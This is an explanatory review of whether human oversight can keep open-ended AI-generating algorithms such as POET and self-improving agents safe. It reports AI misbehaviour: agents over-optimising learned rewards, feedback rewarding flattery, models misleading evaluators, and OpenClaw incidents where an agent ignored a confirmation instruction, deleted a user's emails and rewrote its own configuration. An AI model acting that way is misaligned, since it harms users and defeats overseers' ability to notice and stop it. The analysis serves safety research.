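# Human oversight as a safeguard for open-ended AI-generating algorithms

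## Open-ended algorithms, AI-generating algorithms and human feedback

An open-ended algorithm is a computer search that keeps producing new and different things instead of optimising towards one fixed goal. Its outputs, which researchers call artifacts, can be pictures, programs, proofs, robot controllers or the training courses on which robot controllers learn. A more ambitious type, the AI-generating algorithm, is meant to produce general artificial intelligence by automatically learning the parts that engineers now design by hand. Both ideas draw on biological evolution, which produced human minds without a plan. Because an open-ended search has no fixed goal, nobody can steer it by writing down the right one, so some researchers suggest keeping people in the loop to select, guide and stop what it produces. Whether this works depends on how the search runs and what people can judge.

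### Search without a fixed goal

Most machine learning is what Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, call directed search. An engineer writes down an objective, such as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly, and the algorithm adjusts the system to raise that score. Open-ended search runs a different loop:

1. Vary an existing artifact, by a random change or a more deliberate edit.
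2. Evaluate the result, including how far it differs from what came before.
3. If it passes, add it to the archive, the stored set of past artifacts.
4. Choose from the archive what to vary next, and start again.

Stanley, Lehman and Soros argued for this loop in a 2017 essay for O'Reilly. A search that selects for walking speed will discard a precursor to wings, because the precursor does not make anything walk faster. Their alternative, novelty search, ignores speed and selects only for behaviour unlike anything earlier in the run. Starting from simulated two-legged robots that could not walk, it produced robots that could, and they walked better on average than those from a search that selected for walking. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) makes the same point with a historical example. Rewarding engineers for heating food ever faster would not have led to the microwave oven, because the invention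 came out of work on radar.

Novelty search eventually runs out of new solutions, though, because there are only so many interesting ways to walk. Stanley, Lehman and Soros concluded that lasting open-endedness needs new problems as well as new solutions. In nature, for example, trees were one solution to the problem of survival, and their existence made it possible for giraffes to evolve.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness relative to an observer, the person or model from whose standpoint a system's artifacts count as new and learnable. A stream of aircraft designs may be novel to a mouse, but the mouse learns nothing from it. A student of aerospace engineering finds the same designs both surprising and instructive, so the system is open-ended for the student.

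People can steer a search as well as watch it. Human steering is any human action that changes what the search keeps, varies or stops producing. In Picbreeder, an online experiment from Stanley's lab, users supplied the fourth step of the loop by breeding new images from one another's images, and the archive grew to include insects, animals and faces.

Designers have less control over an open-ended search than over a directed one. In directed search, the written objective is close to what the engineer wants, whereas in open-ended search, as Ecoffet and colleagues point out, it is more like a guess about which pressures will eventually produce something good. Evolution, for example, produced intelligence even though the only incentive was to survive and reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues expect such indirect incentives to be harder to control.

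### POET: obstacle courses and walkers that develop together

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that runs the loop in a world simple enough for people to watch. A simulated two-legged walker crosses a two-dimensional obstacle course. A short list of numbers specifies each course's stump height, gap width, step size, number of steps and ground roughness. Every course has its own agent, a small neural network that moves the walker's hips and knees. A run begins with one flat course and one untrained agent.

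POET then repeats three steps. It creates new courses by randomly changing the numbers that define existing ones, but only if the existing course's agent scores at least 200, which roughly means reaching the end. It trains each agent on its own course. It also periodically tests each agent on the other courses, and if another agent beats a course's current one, a copy of the better agent replaces it.

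POET adds a new course to the population only if the agent paired with it scores between 50 and 300, so that the course is neither too hard nor too easy, and it gives priority to the most novel candidates. The experiments kept 20 courses active at a time. Once the population is full, POET moves the oldest course to an archive, which it checks to avoid repeatedly generating similar courses.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the detours mattered by training new agents directly on courses that POET had generated and solved, using the same optimiser. A course counted as solved at a score of 230. The best of five direct attempts scored 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rugged ground and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Those agents had learnt to walk up to the obstacle and stop, because falling loses 100 points. A conventional curriculum of gradually harder courses, with the same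 computing budget, often solved the easier targets but failed on the harder ones. When the researchers switched off the transfer of agents between courses, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category.

One episode from these runs shows how transfer can improve an agent through training that its original task would not have suggested. An agent on flat ground had learnt to shuffle forward without fully standing up. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where the crouch made it stumble, and over several hundred iterations it learnt to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright walker transferred back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the old gait with the same amount of computation.

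The comparison favours POET because the test courses were ones it had already solved. It shows that the route to a solution matters, but not that POET could reach a hard course that someone else picked. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET cannot guarantee reaching any target chosen in advance. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control such a system, because its designers cannot predict what it will produce.

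No person intervenes while POET runs, but people choose the reward, the thresholds, the obstacles and the measure of novelty beforehand. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) reduced even that role. The original POET measured novelty as the distance between hand-picked features such as stump height. The new version runs all current and archived agents on a candidate course, ranks them, and counts the course as new if the ranking is unfamiliar. It also replaces the fixed list of obstacles with a neural network that can generate much more varied terrain. Both changes made the search more creative by removing limits set by the designers' own ideas.

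### The three pillars of an AI-generating algorithm

POET was a first step in a larger programme. In Clune's account, most AI research follows a manual path: researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, and someone will later have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He proposed having algorithms learn the building blocks instead. His main evidence is the history of the field. In computer vision, for instance, researchers first programmed systems by hand. Later they designed the visual features by hand and let a program learn how to use them. From about 2012 they let the program learn everything, with better results. Clune cites evolution as proof that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, though it took an enormous amount of computation.

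The proposal has three pillars. In the first, learned architectures, a search program finds the layout of the neural network. Architecture search had produced record results on standard image benchmarks by 2019.

The second pillar is learned learning algorithms. An outer training process runs over many tasks and rewards a network for learning each new task quickly. One family of methods searches for starting weights that let the network learn quickly under a fixed training rule. Another trains a network with memory until its internal activity works as a learning algorithm.

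Clune considers the third pillar, generating environments, the hardest and least studied. An algorithm has to produce the training environments, their order and the reward that defines success in each. He doubts that anyone could do this by defining intelligence and optimising for it, because an IQ test gives no signal until an agent has something like a child's intelligence. Selecting bacteria by their IQ scores, for example, would get nowhere. He favours open-ended search like POET, which needs no definition of general AI because "we will know it when we see it".

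A human observer would have a large job, and one of Clune's own examples suggests how strange it could become. He and his collaborators trained networks to generate training data for other networks. A student network learned to read handwritten digits four times faster from this data than from real examples, even though people would not recognise the generated images as digits. People could still verify the result by testing the student on real digits. This suggests that people can check an artifact they can't interpret, as long as they have a test they trust.

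Clune thought the AI-generating path was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, though he was highly uncertain. In the same paper, he described safety concerns specific to the AI-generating path.

### Training on human preferences

The best-known way to put human judgement into machine learning addresses a similar difficulty, which is that for many tasks nobody can write a rule for scoring attempts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Their method asks people which of two attempts looks better.

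Preference-based training has three parts that run at the same time. An agent practises, and the program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from its behaviour. A person watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the preference model, learns from these choices to score behaviour, so that the preferred clips tend to get higher scores, much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. The agent trains to raise its scores, and the person continues to compare clips of its new behaviour.

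This method needs little human feedback. A simulated robot learnt to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. On a set of standard robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true score. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

The other 99% of the time, the preference model replaces human judgement, and it can be wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent playing the video game Pong learnt to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the agent optimised for that part alone. This kind of failure is called over-optimisation, in which an agent optimises a learned proxy so heavily that the proxy's score rises while true quality falls.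 The remedy in 2017 was to keep asking people for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

### Where human judgement gives out

Asking again helps only if the person can answer well, and even in these small experiments people sometimes could not. In the game Q*bert, agents trained on real human comparisons never got past the first level, and the researchers suggested this may be because short clips of the game are confusing to watch. In the robotics tasks, the standard reward penalises large forces at the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because people cannot see those forces in a video.

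The evaluation limit is the point beyond which people cannot reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. It lies beyond the limit of what they could do themselves. For example, anyone can recognise a backflip, even though hardly anyone could steer a robot through one joint by joint. More time, more expertise or a good test moves the evaluation limit further out, while longer or stranger outputs bring it closer.

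The kind of error in human feedback matters as much as the amount. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Random errors average out over many comparisons, but the preference model learns a consistent error as if it were a preference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes how, past the limit of human evaluation, feedback starts to reward behaviour that only looks good, including misleading information and flattery. Assisted evaluation, often called scalable oversight, tries to extend that limit by using AI to help a weaker judge assess stronger outputs. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), such a method must stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning being assessed.

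Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. Open-ended search is designed to produce many candidates. POET, for example, generated up to 512 candidate courses in each round of reproduction. Christiano's contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison. At that pace, a person would need roughly 25 to 45 minutes per round to look once at 512 candidates.

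### Why the question is current

Language models have replaced random mutation and hand-written rules in some steps of the loop. Hughes and colleagues noted in 2024 that one model can both vary artifacts and select which to pursue, because its training data reflect human notions of what is interesting. When it selects, it acts as a model of interestingness, predicting which new tasks or artifacts people would find worth pursuing. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces the development from systems in which a language model edits programs to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code and tests the result. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) builds on the same loop, with a growing archive of agent variants from which the program picks a starting point for the next self-modification. *Hyperagents* (2026) aims to improve the mechanism that produces novelty as well as the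 artifacts. AI developers report that AI does a growing share of their own research and writes most of their new code. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that the human judge at the end of the process is fast becoming its weak point.

A person in such a loop can choose what the search varies next, compare examples to train a preference model, or stop the run. How much safety does this oversight provide, and for how long?

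## What the proposals claim for human steering

No researcher working on open-ended routes to advanced AI claims that human oversight is enough to make such a system safe. The founding proposal has no plan for oversight while the algorithm runs. Later papers describe what people could do, but only under conditions that nobody yet knows how to meet.

### Noticing in time

In 2019, Clune gave people one task in an AI-generating algorithm, recognizing general AI when they see it. That spares researchers from defining intelligence, but near the end of the same paper he explained that it is not enough for safety, because progress might come in a jump. A researcher could combine the right building blocks with an amount of computation that had never produced much before, and start a process that keeps innovating by itself. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected visible progress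 first. But he also thought that, like a science-fiction scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find it has created sentient life, the first person to succeed might not know it until afterwards.

The two statements are compatible, because people can only recognise something that already exists. The scientist may recognise general AI in the morning, but by then it has been running all night. Recognition would work as a safeguard only if someone watched the run continuously and knew which early signs called for stopping it. Clune describes neither the monitoring nor the signs. An IQ test would be the most obvious warning, but by his own argument the warning would come late.

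Clune gives two more reasons for calling this path more dangerous than building AI by hand. First, designers have less control over the values of what emerges. A simulated world of ruthless competition, copied from evolution, might reward violence and deception without its designer realising it. Someone might use such competition despite the risk if it were faster, or if people believed it was. Second, people who assemble a machine piece by piece learn something about each piece, whereas an AI-generating algorithm produces a large black box. Clune partly qualifies this second reason, since ordinary neural networks are already so hard to understand that the difference may not matter. Both problems make recognition less useful, because a person may see that an agent is intelligent without seeing what it wants, especially if it has learned to deceive through competition.

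The paper's remedies are all actions researchers would take outside the run. Clune recommends that they invest in safety research specific to AI-generating algorithms, stay in constant contact with safety specialists, and take precautions so that any resulting AI shares human values. He does not specify the precautions or assign anyone to select artifacts, approve steps or stop the run. He comes closest to steering when he discusses how to keep the generator of training environments producing worlds relevant to ours. Designers could restrict it to a simulator with our laws of physics, which might make the learned skills easier for people to understand, or give it access to the internet, which might help the resulting AI communicate with us. They would make these choices before the run starts.

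### What people can change

A year later, Ecoffet and colleagues, including Clune, asked whether anyone could control such a search. They distinguish three levels of incentive. The ideal objective is what the experimenter wants, such as general AI that does no harm. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies, such as survival and reproduction. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue once they can learn for themselves. Hunger, for example, is an agent incentive that evolved because it got our ancestors to eat. In rich countries, where food is plentiful, the same hunger now contributes to obesity.

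Things can go wrong between any two levels. If the explicit incentives fail to express the ideal objective, the search produces something nobody wanted. If the agents have developed their own goals, they may behave well in the training environment but badly outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues also ask how anyone would find out what an evolved agent is doing, and whether it would object to being switched off.

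A gap between the levels can also be beneficial. Ecoffet and colleagues examine evolution as though its ideal objective had been beneficial general intelligence. Much of what people value, including love, justice and creativity, comes from humans pursuing things other than reproduction. Strictly enforcing evolution's explicit incentive would have removed all of it as inefficient. Open-ended search may therefore need agents that outgrow the incentives that produced them, whereas much safety research tries to keep an agent's goals fixed to what its designers specified. An overseer could not assume that an agent's departure from its incentives is a fault. However, the example is weakened by having human judges, who could be expected to approve of human values. An agent that outgrew its incentives could just as easily move away from those values.

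The paper describes human input as "one hope" for making open-ended search safer. People could select which artifacts the search keeps, change the incentives during the run, stop an agent that is about to cause harm, or breed the finished products further. Selecting artifacts and changing incentives both alter the explicit incentives, which lets people add parts of the ideal objective that they never managed to write down. Breeding can influence the agents' own incentives, but only through the behaviour that the breeder sees. Stopping an agent limits the damage but doesn't remove the cause.

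As evidence for this hope, Ecoffet and colleagues cited a 2014 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley combined human selection with novelty search and found that the human input made the search more efficient. Ecoffet and colleagues wanted researchers to test whether it would also make the products safer. They warned that interactive search can be too expensive to run at scale, and asked which kinds of human input achieve the most for the least effort. Among other things, they suggested trying preference models in place of some human choices.

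Selection also comes late, because a person can reject an artifact only after the search has made it and usually after testing it. Ecoffet and colleagues treat finding good artifacts without ever evaluating a catastrophic one as a separate research problem. For instance, testing a controller that makes a robot damage itself damages the robot. They propose a simple exercise in which novelty search must discover as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. A crash in simulation does almost no harm, and they expected many near-term risks to come from agents that work in simulation and fail in the real world. Late selection is a much bigger problem if an agent can affect the outside world while it is being evaluated.

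### Tame foxes and cane toads

Biology offers some evidence on whether people can shape what an open-ended process has produced. Ecoffet and colleagues are encouraged by the breeding of wolves into dogs and by an experiment that produced tame foxes within 30 generations. They also give two discouraging examples. An attempt to increase honey production led to killer bees, and cane toads released in Australia harmed the ecosystem without affecting the problem they were supposed to solve. They conclude that agents can respond well to shaping after the fact, and that safety researchers should be humble about predicting how an intervention will affect a complex ecology.

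The examples don't contradict each other, because they describe different situations. Steering seems to work when the population is enclosed, the selector can see the trait that matters, and there is time for many rounds. A fox breeder keeps the animals in captivity, decides which of them reproduce, and can easily see whether a fox tolerates people. If a litter turns out badly, the breeder can exclude it and try again with the next generation. The people who released the toads made one decision, and after that the toads bred on their own. The bees were meant to produce more honey, but that ordinary purpose gave no protection once they were breeding in the wild.

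A search in a closed simulation is more like the fox farm than Australia. The walkers in POET, for example, can't leave their obstacle courses. But the resemblance weakens as agents become more capable. A fox doesn't know what the breeder is looking for, whereas language models can learn to mislead the people who evaluate them, according to research cited in *Position* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the risks of open-ended AI. An agent with that ability could pass a test for tameness even if it weren't tame.

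Breeding also relies on the breeder understanding more than the animal does. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) puts people in the animal's place, comparing asking humans for feedback on the decisions of a vastly more capable AI to asking a dog whether its owner should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell its owner whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it can't understand the choice between countries, and it won't understand much even after the move. Conitzer doesn't claim that AI will get that far ahead of us, and says he doesn't know how anyone would argue the case either way.

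Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations", because researchers had hardly studied the problem. They compare the designer of an open-ended search to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules but doesn't choose the products. They allow that it may be hopeless to ensure good outcomes from interventions in a complex ecology.

### Understanding the artifacts, then directing the search

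By 2024, language models had made general open-ended systems look more feasible. Hughes and colleagues wrote that year that people could guide such a system only if they understood, at least partly, why a new artifact mattered and had some way to act on that understanding.

Hughes and colleagues argue that developers themselves benefit from keeping a system understandable to people. Under their definition, a system is open-ended for an observer only while that observer can learn from its artifacts. If the artifacts become too complex for people to follow, the system stops being open-ended for people, even if it remains so for a more capable observer. They conclude that keeping humans informed makes a system useful as well as safe.

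This argument is incomplete because a system doesn't stop running when people lose track of it, and its artifacts may still be useful. For example, the training images that Clune's networks generated were useful even though nobody could recognise them as digits. Similarly, a company could profit from a drug or a chip design without understanding why it works. Usefulness therefore gives developers a reason to keep artifacts testable, which is a weaker requirement than keeping them understandable.

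Hughes and colleagues suggest two ways to maintain understanding. One is interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a trained system. Applying current methods to each new domain would take a major effort, so they hope for automated methods that improve as the artifacts become more complex. They acknowledge that this would be difficult, because such a tool would eventually have to explain anything. Their other suggestion is to design the system from the start to explain itself or to teach its human observers. Ecoffet and colleagues had already warned that interpretability is hard because a search that invents new kinds of neural network may produce things that existing tools don't fit, and that neuroscientists are still trying to reverse-engineer the brain that evolution produced.

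Open-ended systems often lack a well-defined objective that someone could modify, so even a well-informed overseer may have nothing to adjust. Hughes and colleagues suggest that human choices could drive the search, as in Picbreeder. They add that a complete solution must bring unexpected and possibly important artifacts to people's attention. They say that how to direct such a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an open problem. Direction also affects usefulness, because a search across all of mathematics could get lost in obscure theorems, and a search across all proteins could fill up with useless ones.

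Open-ended search is hard to steer because pushing it strongly towards what people want discards the odd intermediate steps that make it work. For example, someone who cared only about walking on flat ground would have had no reason to keep POET's course with small stumps, where the flat-ground walker learned to stand up. But if people push gently, they have little influence over where the search goes. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this dilemma by imagining two societies that want the same new technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including better ways of making weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and what they may tell each other, and progress suffers. Ecoffet and colleagues don't know which arrangement between these two gives the most benefit for the least risk.

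Even if people can understand and direct these systems, that might not be enough. Hughes and colleagues warn that people and AI systems can interact in harmful ways even if each is safe on its own. If some failures are unavoidable, they want safety measures that adapt to each failure and become stronger as a result. Such measures depend on people still being able to respond after a failure, so they offer little protection in the case that worried Clune, in which a single run produces something powerful before anyone notices.

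Hughes and colleagues are firmer about the requirements than about the methods. They describe solving these problems as a minimum specification and believe nobody should try to build a powerful open-ended system that lacks the solutions.

### The price of keeping people in the loop

Sheth and colleagues make human involvement central to oversight because people ultimately decide what counts as safe. They say people can monitor artifacts, filter which ones the search builds on, step in when behaviour looks unsafe, and steer exploration towards acceptable areas. They also say that scale and the difficulty of evaluating complex artifacts inherently limit human oversight. Both can be true, because people can have the authority to define safety without being able to check everything against that definition.

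The proposals include several ways to compensate for the limits of human oversight. Automated monitors that use little compute could screen every output and pass suspicious ones to more capable supervisors. Other AI systems could evolve alongside the search and specialise in finding its dangers. Developers could limit how much each artifact differs from the last so that reviewers can keep up, and could restrict what the system can do in the real world.

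Some of these measures shift the problem to another system. If people review only what a monitor passes on, they will miss whatever it misses. An open-ended overseer would be unpredictable for the same reasons as the system it watches, and Sheth and colleagues don't explain who would check it. The limit on change is more promising for human steering because it keeps the search to what people can judge, but it also gives up some of the novelty that justified the search.

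Approval also has to be repeated, because an artifact that people judge safe today may lead to one that isn't. Sheth and colleagues support this with reported incidents involving OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. In one, a user had told the agent to ask for confirmation before acting. The program dropped that instruction while condensing the agent's full working memory, and the agent started deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are individual reports about agents that are not fully open-ended, but the people involved had trouble with two of the simplest tasks in oversight, noticing a problem and stopping the agent.

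Sheth and colleagues believe that improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily makes the third worse. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its library of add-on skills grew beyond 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the library. These figures show that OpenClaw grew faster than its security, but they are far from proof that no design could do better. Some loss of speed is hard to avoid with human review, though, because if a person must approve every artifact, the search can go no faster than that person. Sheth and colleagues would accept more freedom in art and games, and slower exploration in areas such as drug discovery.

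Some researchers expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour without outside control. Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled setting may not carry over to long runs with few constraints. Others point out that open-ended methods already make AI more robust by generating varied attacks for developers to test against. Sheth and colleagues agree, but note that the same creativity can produce failures nobody has tested for.

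The most important objection for human steering is that safety constraints on such systems may not work, or may remove what makes them valuable. Sheth and colleagues answer that early analysis can reduce harm and prevent excessive regulation later, and that they don't want to constrain development broadly. This answer justifies looking for constraints that work, but it gives no reason to expect that any exist. Their reluctance to constrain development broadly also fits poorly with their position statement, which says that the risks must be addressed "before further development".

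### Doing the research together

*AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes involving people in the research that produces artifacts, so that they don't have to catch up with each one when reviewing it after it is finished. Weston and Foerster, who work at Meta, contrast this with self-improving AI, which they describe as an effort to remove humans from the loop as quickly as possible. In co-improvement, people build the first system and then work with it on every stage of AI research, from choosing problems and designing experiments to analysing errors and developing safety methods. Developers would measure how well an AI collaborates on research and train it to do better, much as they have done with coding.

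Foerster, Clune and others earlier wrote *The AI Scientist*, a paper about fully automating open-ended scientific discovery. Foerster and Weston now distinguish their goal of better research from the aim of full automation, which is to produce more research.

Proponents of human-AI co-improvement claim that it would be both faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement. This contradicts the three-way trade-off that Sheth and colleagues describe. The argument for speed is that major advances have needed new data and new methods together, as when the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures and the AlexNet neural network transformed computer vision. Researchers tried many approaches that failed before they found such combinations. Proponents argue that a team of people and AI should find the next one sooner, since the two are currently good at different things. The argument for safety is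 that people who take part in each step have more opportunities to guide the outcome, whereas a fully autonomous system might set out to "solve AI" without taking human needs into account.

In co-improvement, Weston and Foerster also want the AI to improve its human partners' knowledge and abilities. In the other proposals, human judgement stays roughly the same while the artifacts become harder to judge. If co-improvement worked, people's ability to evaluate the artifacts would grow as well. Weston and Foerster regard scalable oversight as a related idea, but they want humans and AI to help each other, with the AI pointing out flaws in its own design. Their position paper reports no experiment on whether people would keep up.

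The argument about speed holds only while people contribute something that the AI lacks. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people on more and more tasks, and in the long run on all of them by a large margin. A human partner would then slow the work down, and a competitor could gain time by leaving people out. Weston and Foerster also expect co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, just as the autonomous approach would. Yet they want humans to remain a necessary part of all kinds of decisions, and they don't explain what would keep people necessary once such a system exists. Their case is therefore strongest for the period before then.

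People could also remain in the process without having much influence on it. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs its own better successors, should go ahead. The group had to ask whether the term covers a process in which the AI does all the research and people only supply hardware or approve proposed steps. Conitzer worries that people in this role could lose track of what is happening and approve the next step anyway because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI's arguments about its successor.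 The comparison also applies to people who work as the AI's research partners, because they too can only approve the work once they can no longer follow it.

### What Clune and his co-founders say now

Clune has since co-founded Recursive, a company that aims to build self-improving AI, with Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the 2024 paper by Hughes and colleagues. Recursive states on its website that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms, starting with AI research. The company also promises to prioritise safety. DCVC, one of its investors, writes in its profile *Recursive Superintelligence* that the AI is supposed to improve itself "without continuous input from human researchers".

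In a May 2026 interview, *What happens when AI starts building itself?*, one of the founders said more specifically that the company wants to automate the whole process of coming up with research ideas, implementing them and validating them. Validation is a natural place for a human judge, so automating it leaves people with less to do. People could still set the goals, inspect results or halt a run. The investors' profiles and interviews don't describe such a role, but they are not technical plans.

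Clune gives the fullest explanation in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. He believes that superintelligence could cure diseases and create abundance, and that these benefits outweigh the risks. He also believes that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help build it. His 2019 paper expressed both beliefs more cautiously. In the essay, he adds that open-ended methods such as Rainbow Teaming, Automated Capability Discovery and Foundation Model Self-Play can make AI safer by automatically searching for surprising abilities and weaknesses in AI models so that developers can fix them.

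These tools give Clune's case for safety more substance than it had in 2019, but they don't provide human steering. He promises that Recursive will expand its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. However, he doesn't name a level of risk at which the company would stop, or anyone who could make it stop.

Conitzer objects to handing safety research over to AI completely. He argues that the system people set up before stepping back would be their last piece of safety work, so it would have to be right at that moment. He doubts they would get it right, because leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years that he is not sure anyone clearly anticipated. Clune doesn't say people would step back completely, so the force of the objection depends on how much of its safety work Recursive automates.

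### How the claims compare

| Proposal | What people do | What this is meant to secure | How confident the authors are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clune, 2019 | Recognise general AI when it appears; take unspecified precautions | A search that needs no definition of intelligence; AI with human values | Expects the approach to be more dangerous than building AI by hand |
| Ecoffet and colleagues, 2020 | Select artifacts, change incentives, stop agents, breed the products | Safer products from a search that designers control only indirectly | Call it a hope and ask for experiments |
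| Hughes and colleagues, 2024 | Understand artifacts, then direct the search | Artifacts that are safe, useful and still understandable | Sure that it is necessary; consider direction unsolved |
| Weston and Foerster, 2025 | Carry out AI research jointly with AI | Faster progress and more chances to guide it | Confident, without experiments |
| Sheth and colleagues, 2026 | Define safety, monitor, filter and intervene | Early detection of unsafe developments | Sure that it is central, and that it is insufficient alone |
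| Clune, essay on Recursive | No described role during a run | Automated tools are to find and fix failures | Expects benefits to outweigh risks |

Hughes et al. and Sheth et al. both cite Picbreeder when they discuss people steering an open-ended search. Picbreeder's users bred harmless pictures and could see at a glance which ones were worth keeping. AI-generated agents could cause harm, and an overseer couldn't judge them at a glance.

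## Theory: is steering by selection the same as preference-based training?

Researchers in both fields have noticed the resemblance. When Christiano and colleagues introduced their method in 2017, they listed Picbreeder among earlier work on optimising with human preferences. In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues suggested using preference models in open-ended search.

Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) extended this idea in *OMNI*, a system that asks a language model which tasks people would find interesting for an agent to learn next. They expect any such model of interestingness to develop faults once a search optimises against it, as Goodhart's law predicts for any measure that becomes a target. They propose to keep correcting the model with human evaluations of its output. They call this Open-Endedness with Human Feedback, after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for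 preference-based training of language models. A short appendix on safety also suggests using human feedback to keep the search aligned with human values, and AI feedback to avoid dangerous tasks. The paper leaves open how well either would work.

If human steering is equivalent to preference-based training, it has the same limits, and researchers already know a good deal about those. We can check whether the two are equivalent by writing both procedures in the same notation.

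### How preference-based training works

Suppose every output x has a hidden score r(x) that reflects how much people like it. The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians proposed in 1952, turns the scores of two outputs into the probability that a person prefers one of them:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, a two-point lead to 88% and a three-point lead to 95%. In the work by Christiano and colleagues, a and b were video clips, and a clip's score was the sum of the rewards predicted for each moment in it.

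Nobody can observe r, so the program fits an estimate, r̂, to the choices people make. It adjusts a neural network to minimise

loss = − Σ log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected))

over all the comparisons collected so far. A prediction that gave the preferred clip a 95% chance adds 0.05 to the loss, while one that gave it 5% adds 3.0, so confident mistakes are expensive. A tie counts as half a win for each clip.

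The formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every score would not change its predictions. Comparisons therefore show which of two outputs a person prefers, but not whether either is acceptable. For example, an engineer might rank a reactor that leaks above one that explodes but disapprove of both. To express that disapproval, the engineer needs a third option, such as building nothing.

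The human work was modest. Christiano and colleagues also used 800 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to run on one leg and about 1,300 to teach an agent to keep level with other cars in the driving game Enduro. Standard Atari games took 5,500. On those games, a set of human comparisons often worked about as well as a set 40% smaller that was generated without errors from the true score. The researchers suggested that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the contractors' uneven work pace might explain the difference.

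Once r̂ exists, the program trains a system to score well on it. Let π stand for that system, described by the probability with which it produces each possible output. The agents of 2017 simply maximised r̂. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) added a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and the objective became

maximise E[r̂(x)] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

E[r̂(x)] is the average score of the system's outputs. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the system's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly this movement is penalised. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty is used because a system that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. The penalty keeps the system close to familiar outputs, where r̂ is more likely to be accurate.

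The objective has an exact solution:

π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · e^(r̂(x)/β)

Training multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor that grows with its score. With β = 1, a one-point advantage over another output multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the ratio by about 22,000. An output that the reference model could never produce stays at zero probability, whatever its score.

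### The open-ended loop in the same notation

Let A_t be the archive at round t. The program picks artifacts from A_t, varies them and gives each new candidate x a selection score:

S_t(x) = r̂(x) + λ · N(x, A_t)

N is novelty, for example the average distance between x and the most similar artifacts in the archive, and λ sets how much novelty counts. The best candidates join the archive, and the next round starts from the updated archive, A_(t+1). The program selects for human preferences alone if λ = 0, and it becomes novelty search if r̂ is removed.

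The formula describes a family of searches, and real systems depart from it. In Picbreeder, people's choices replaced r̂, and novelty counted only as far as users valued it. POET used fixed score limits instead of a preference model. OMNI multiplies instead of adding. It weights each task by how fast the agent's success at it is changing, then multiplies that weight by 0.001 if a language model classifies the task as boring. The language model's input includes a list of tasks the agent already does well, so the classification takes novelty into account.

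Steering by selection and preference-based training can both use human comparisons to fit a model that stands in for human judgement, and both optimise against that model. This exposes both to over-optimisation, as experiments with preference models have confirmed. However, the version of OMNI that Zhang and colleagues tested doesn't collect human comparisons. It relies on what GPT-3 and GPT-4 learned from human writing, and would use comparisons only if the proposed human feedback were added.

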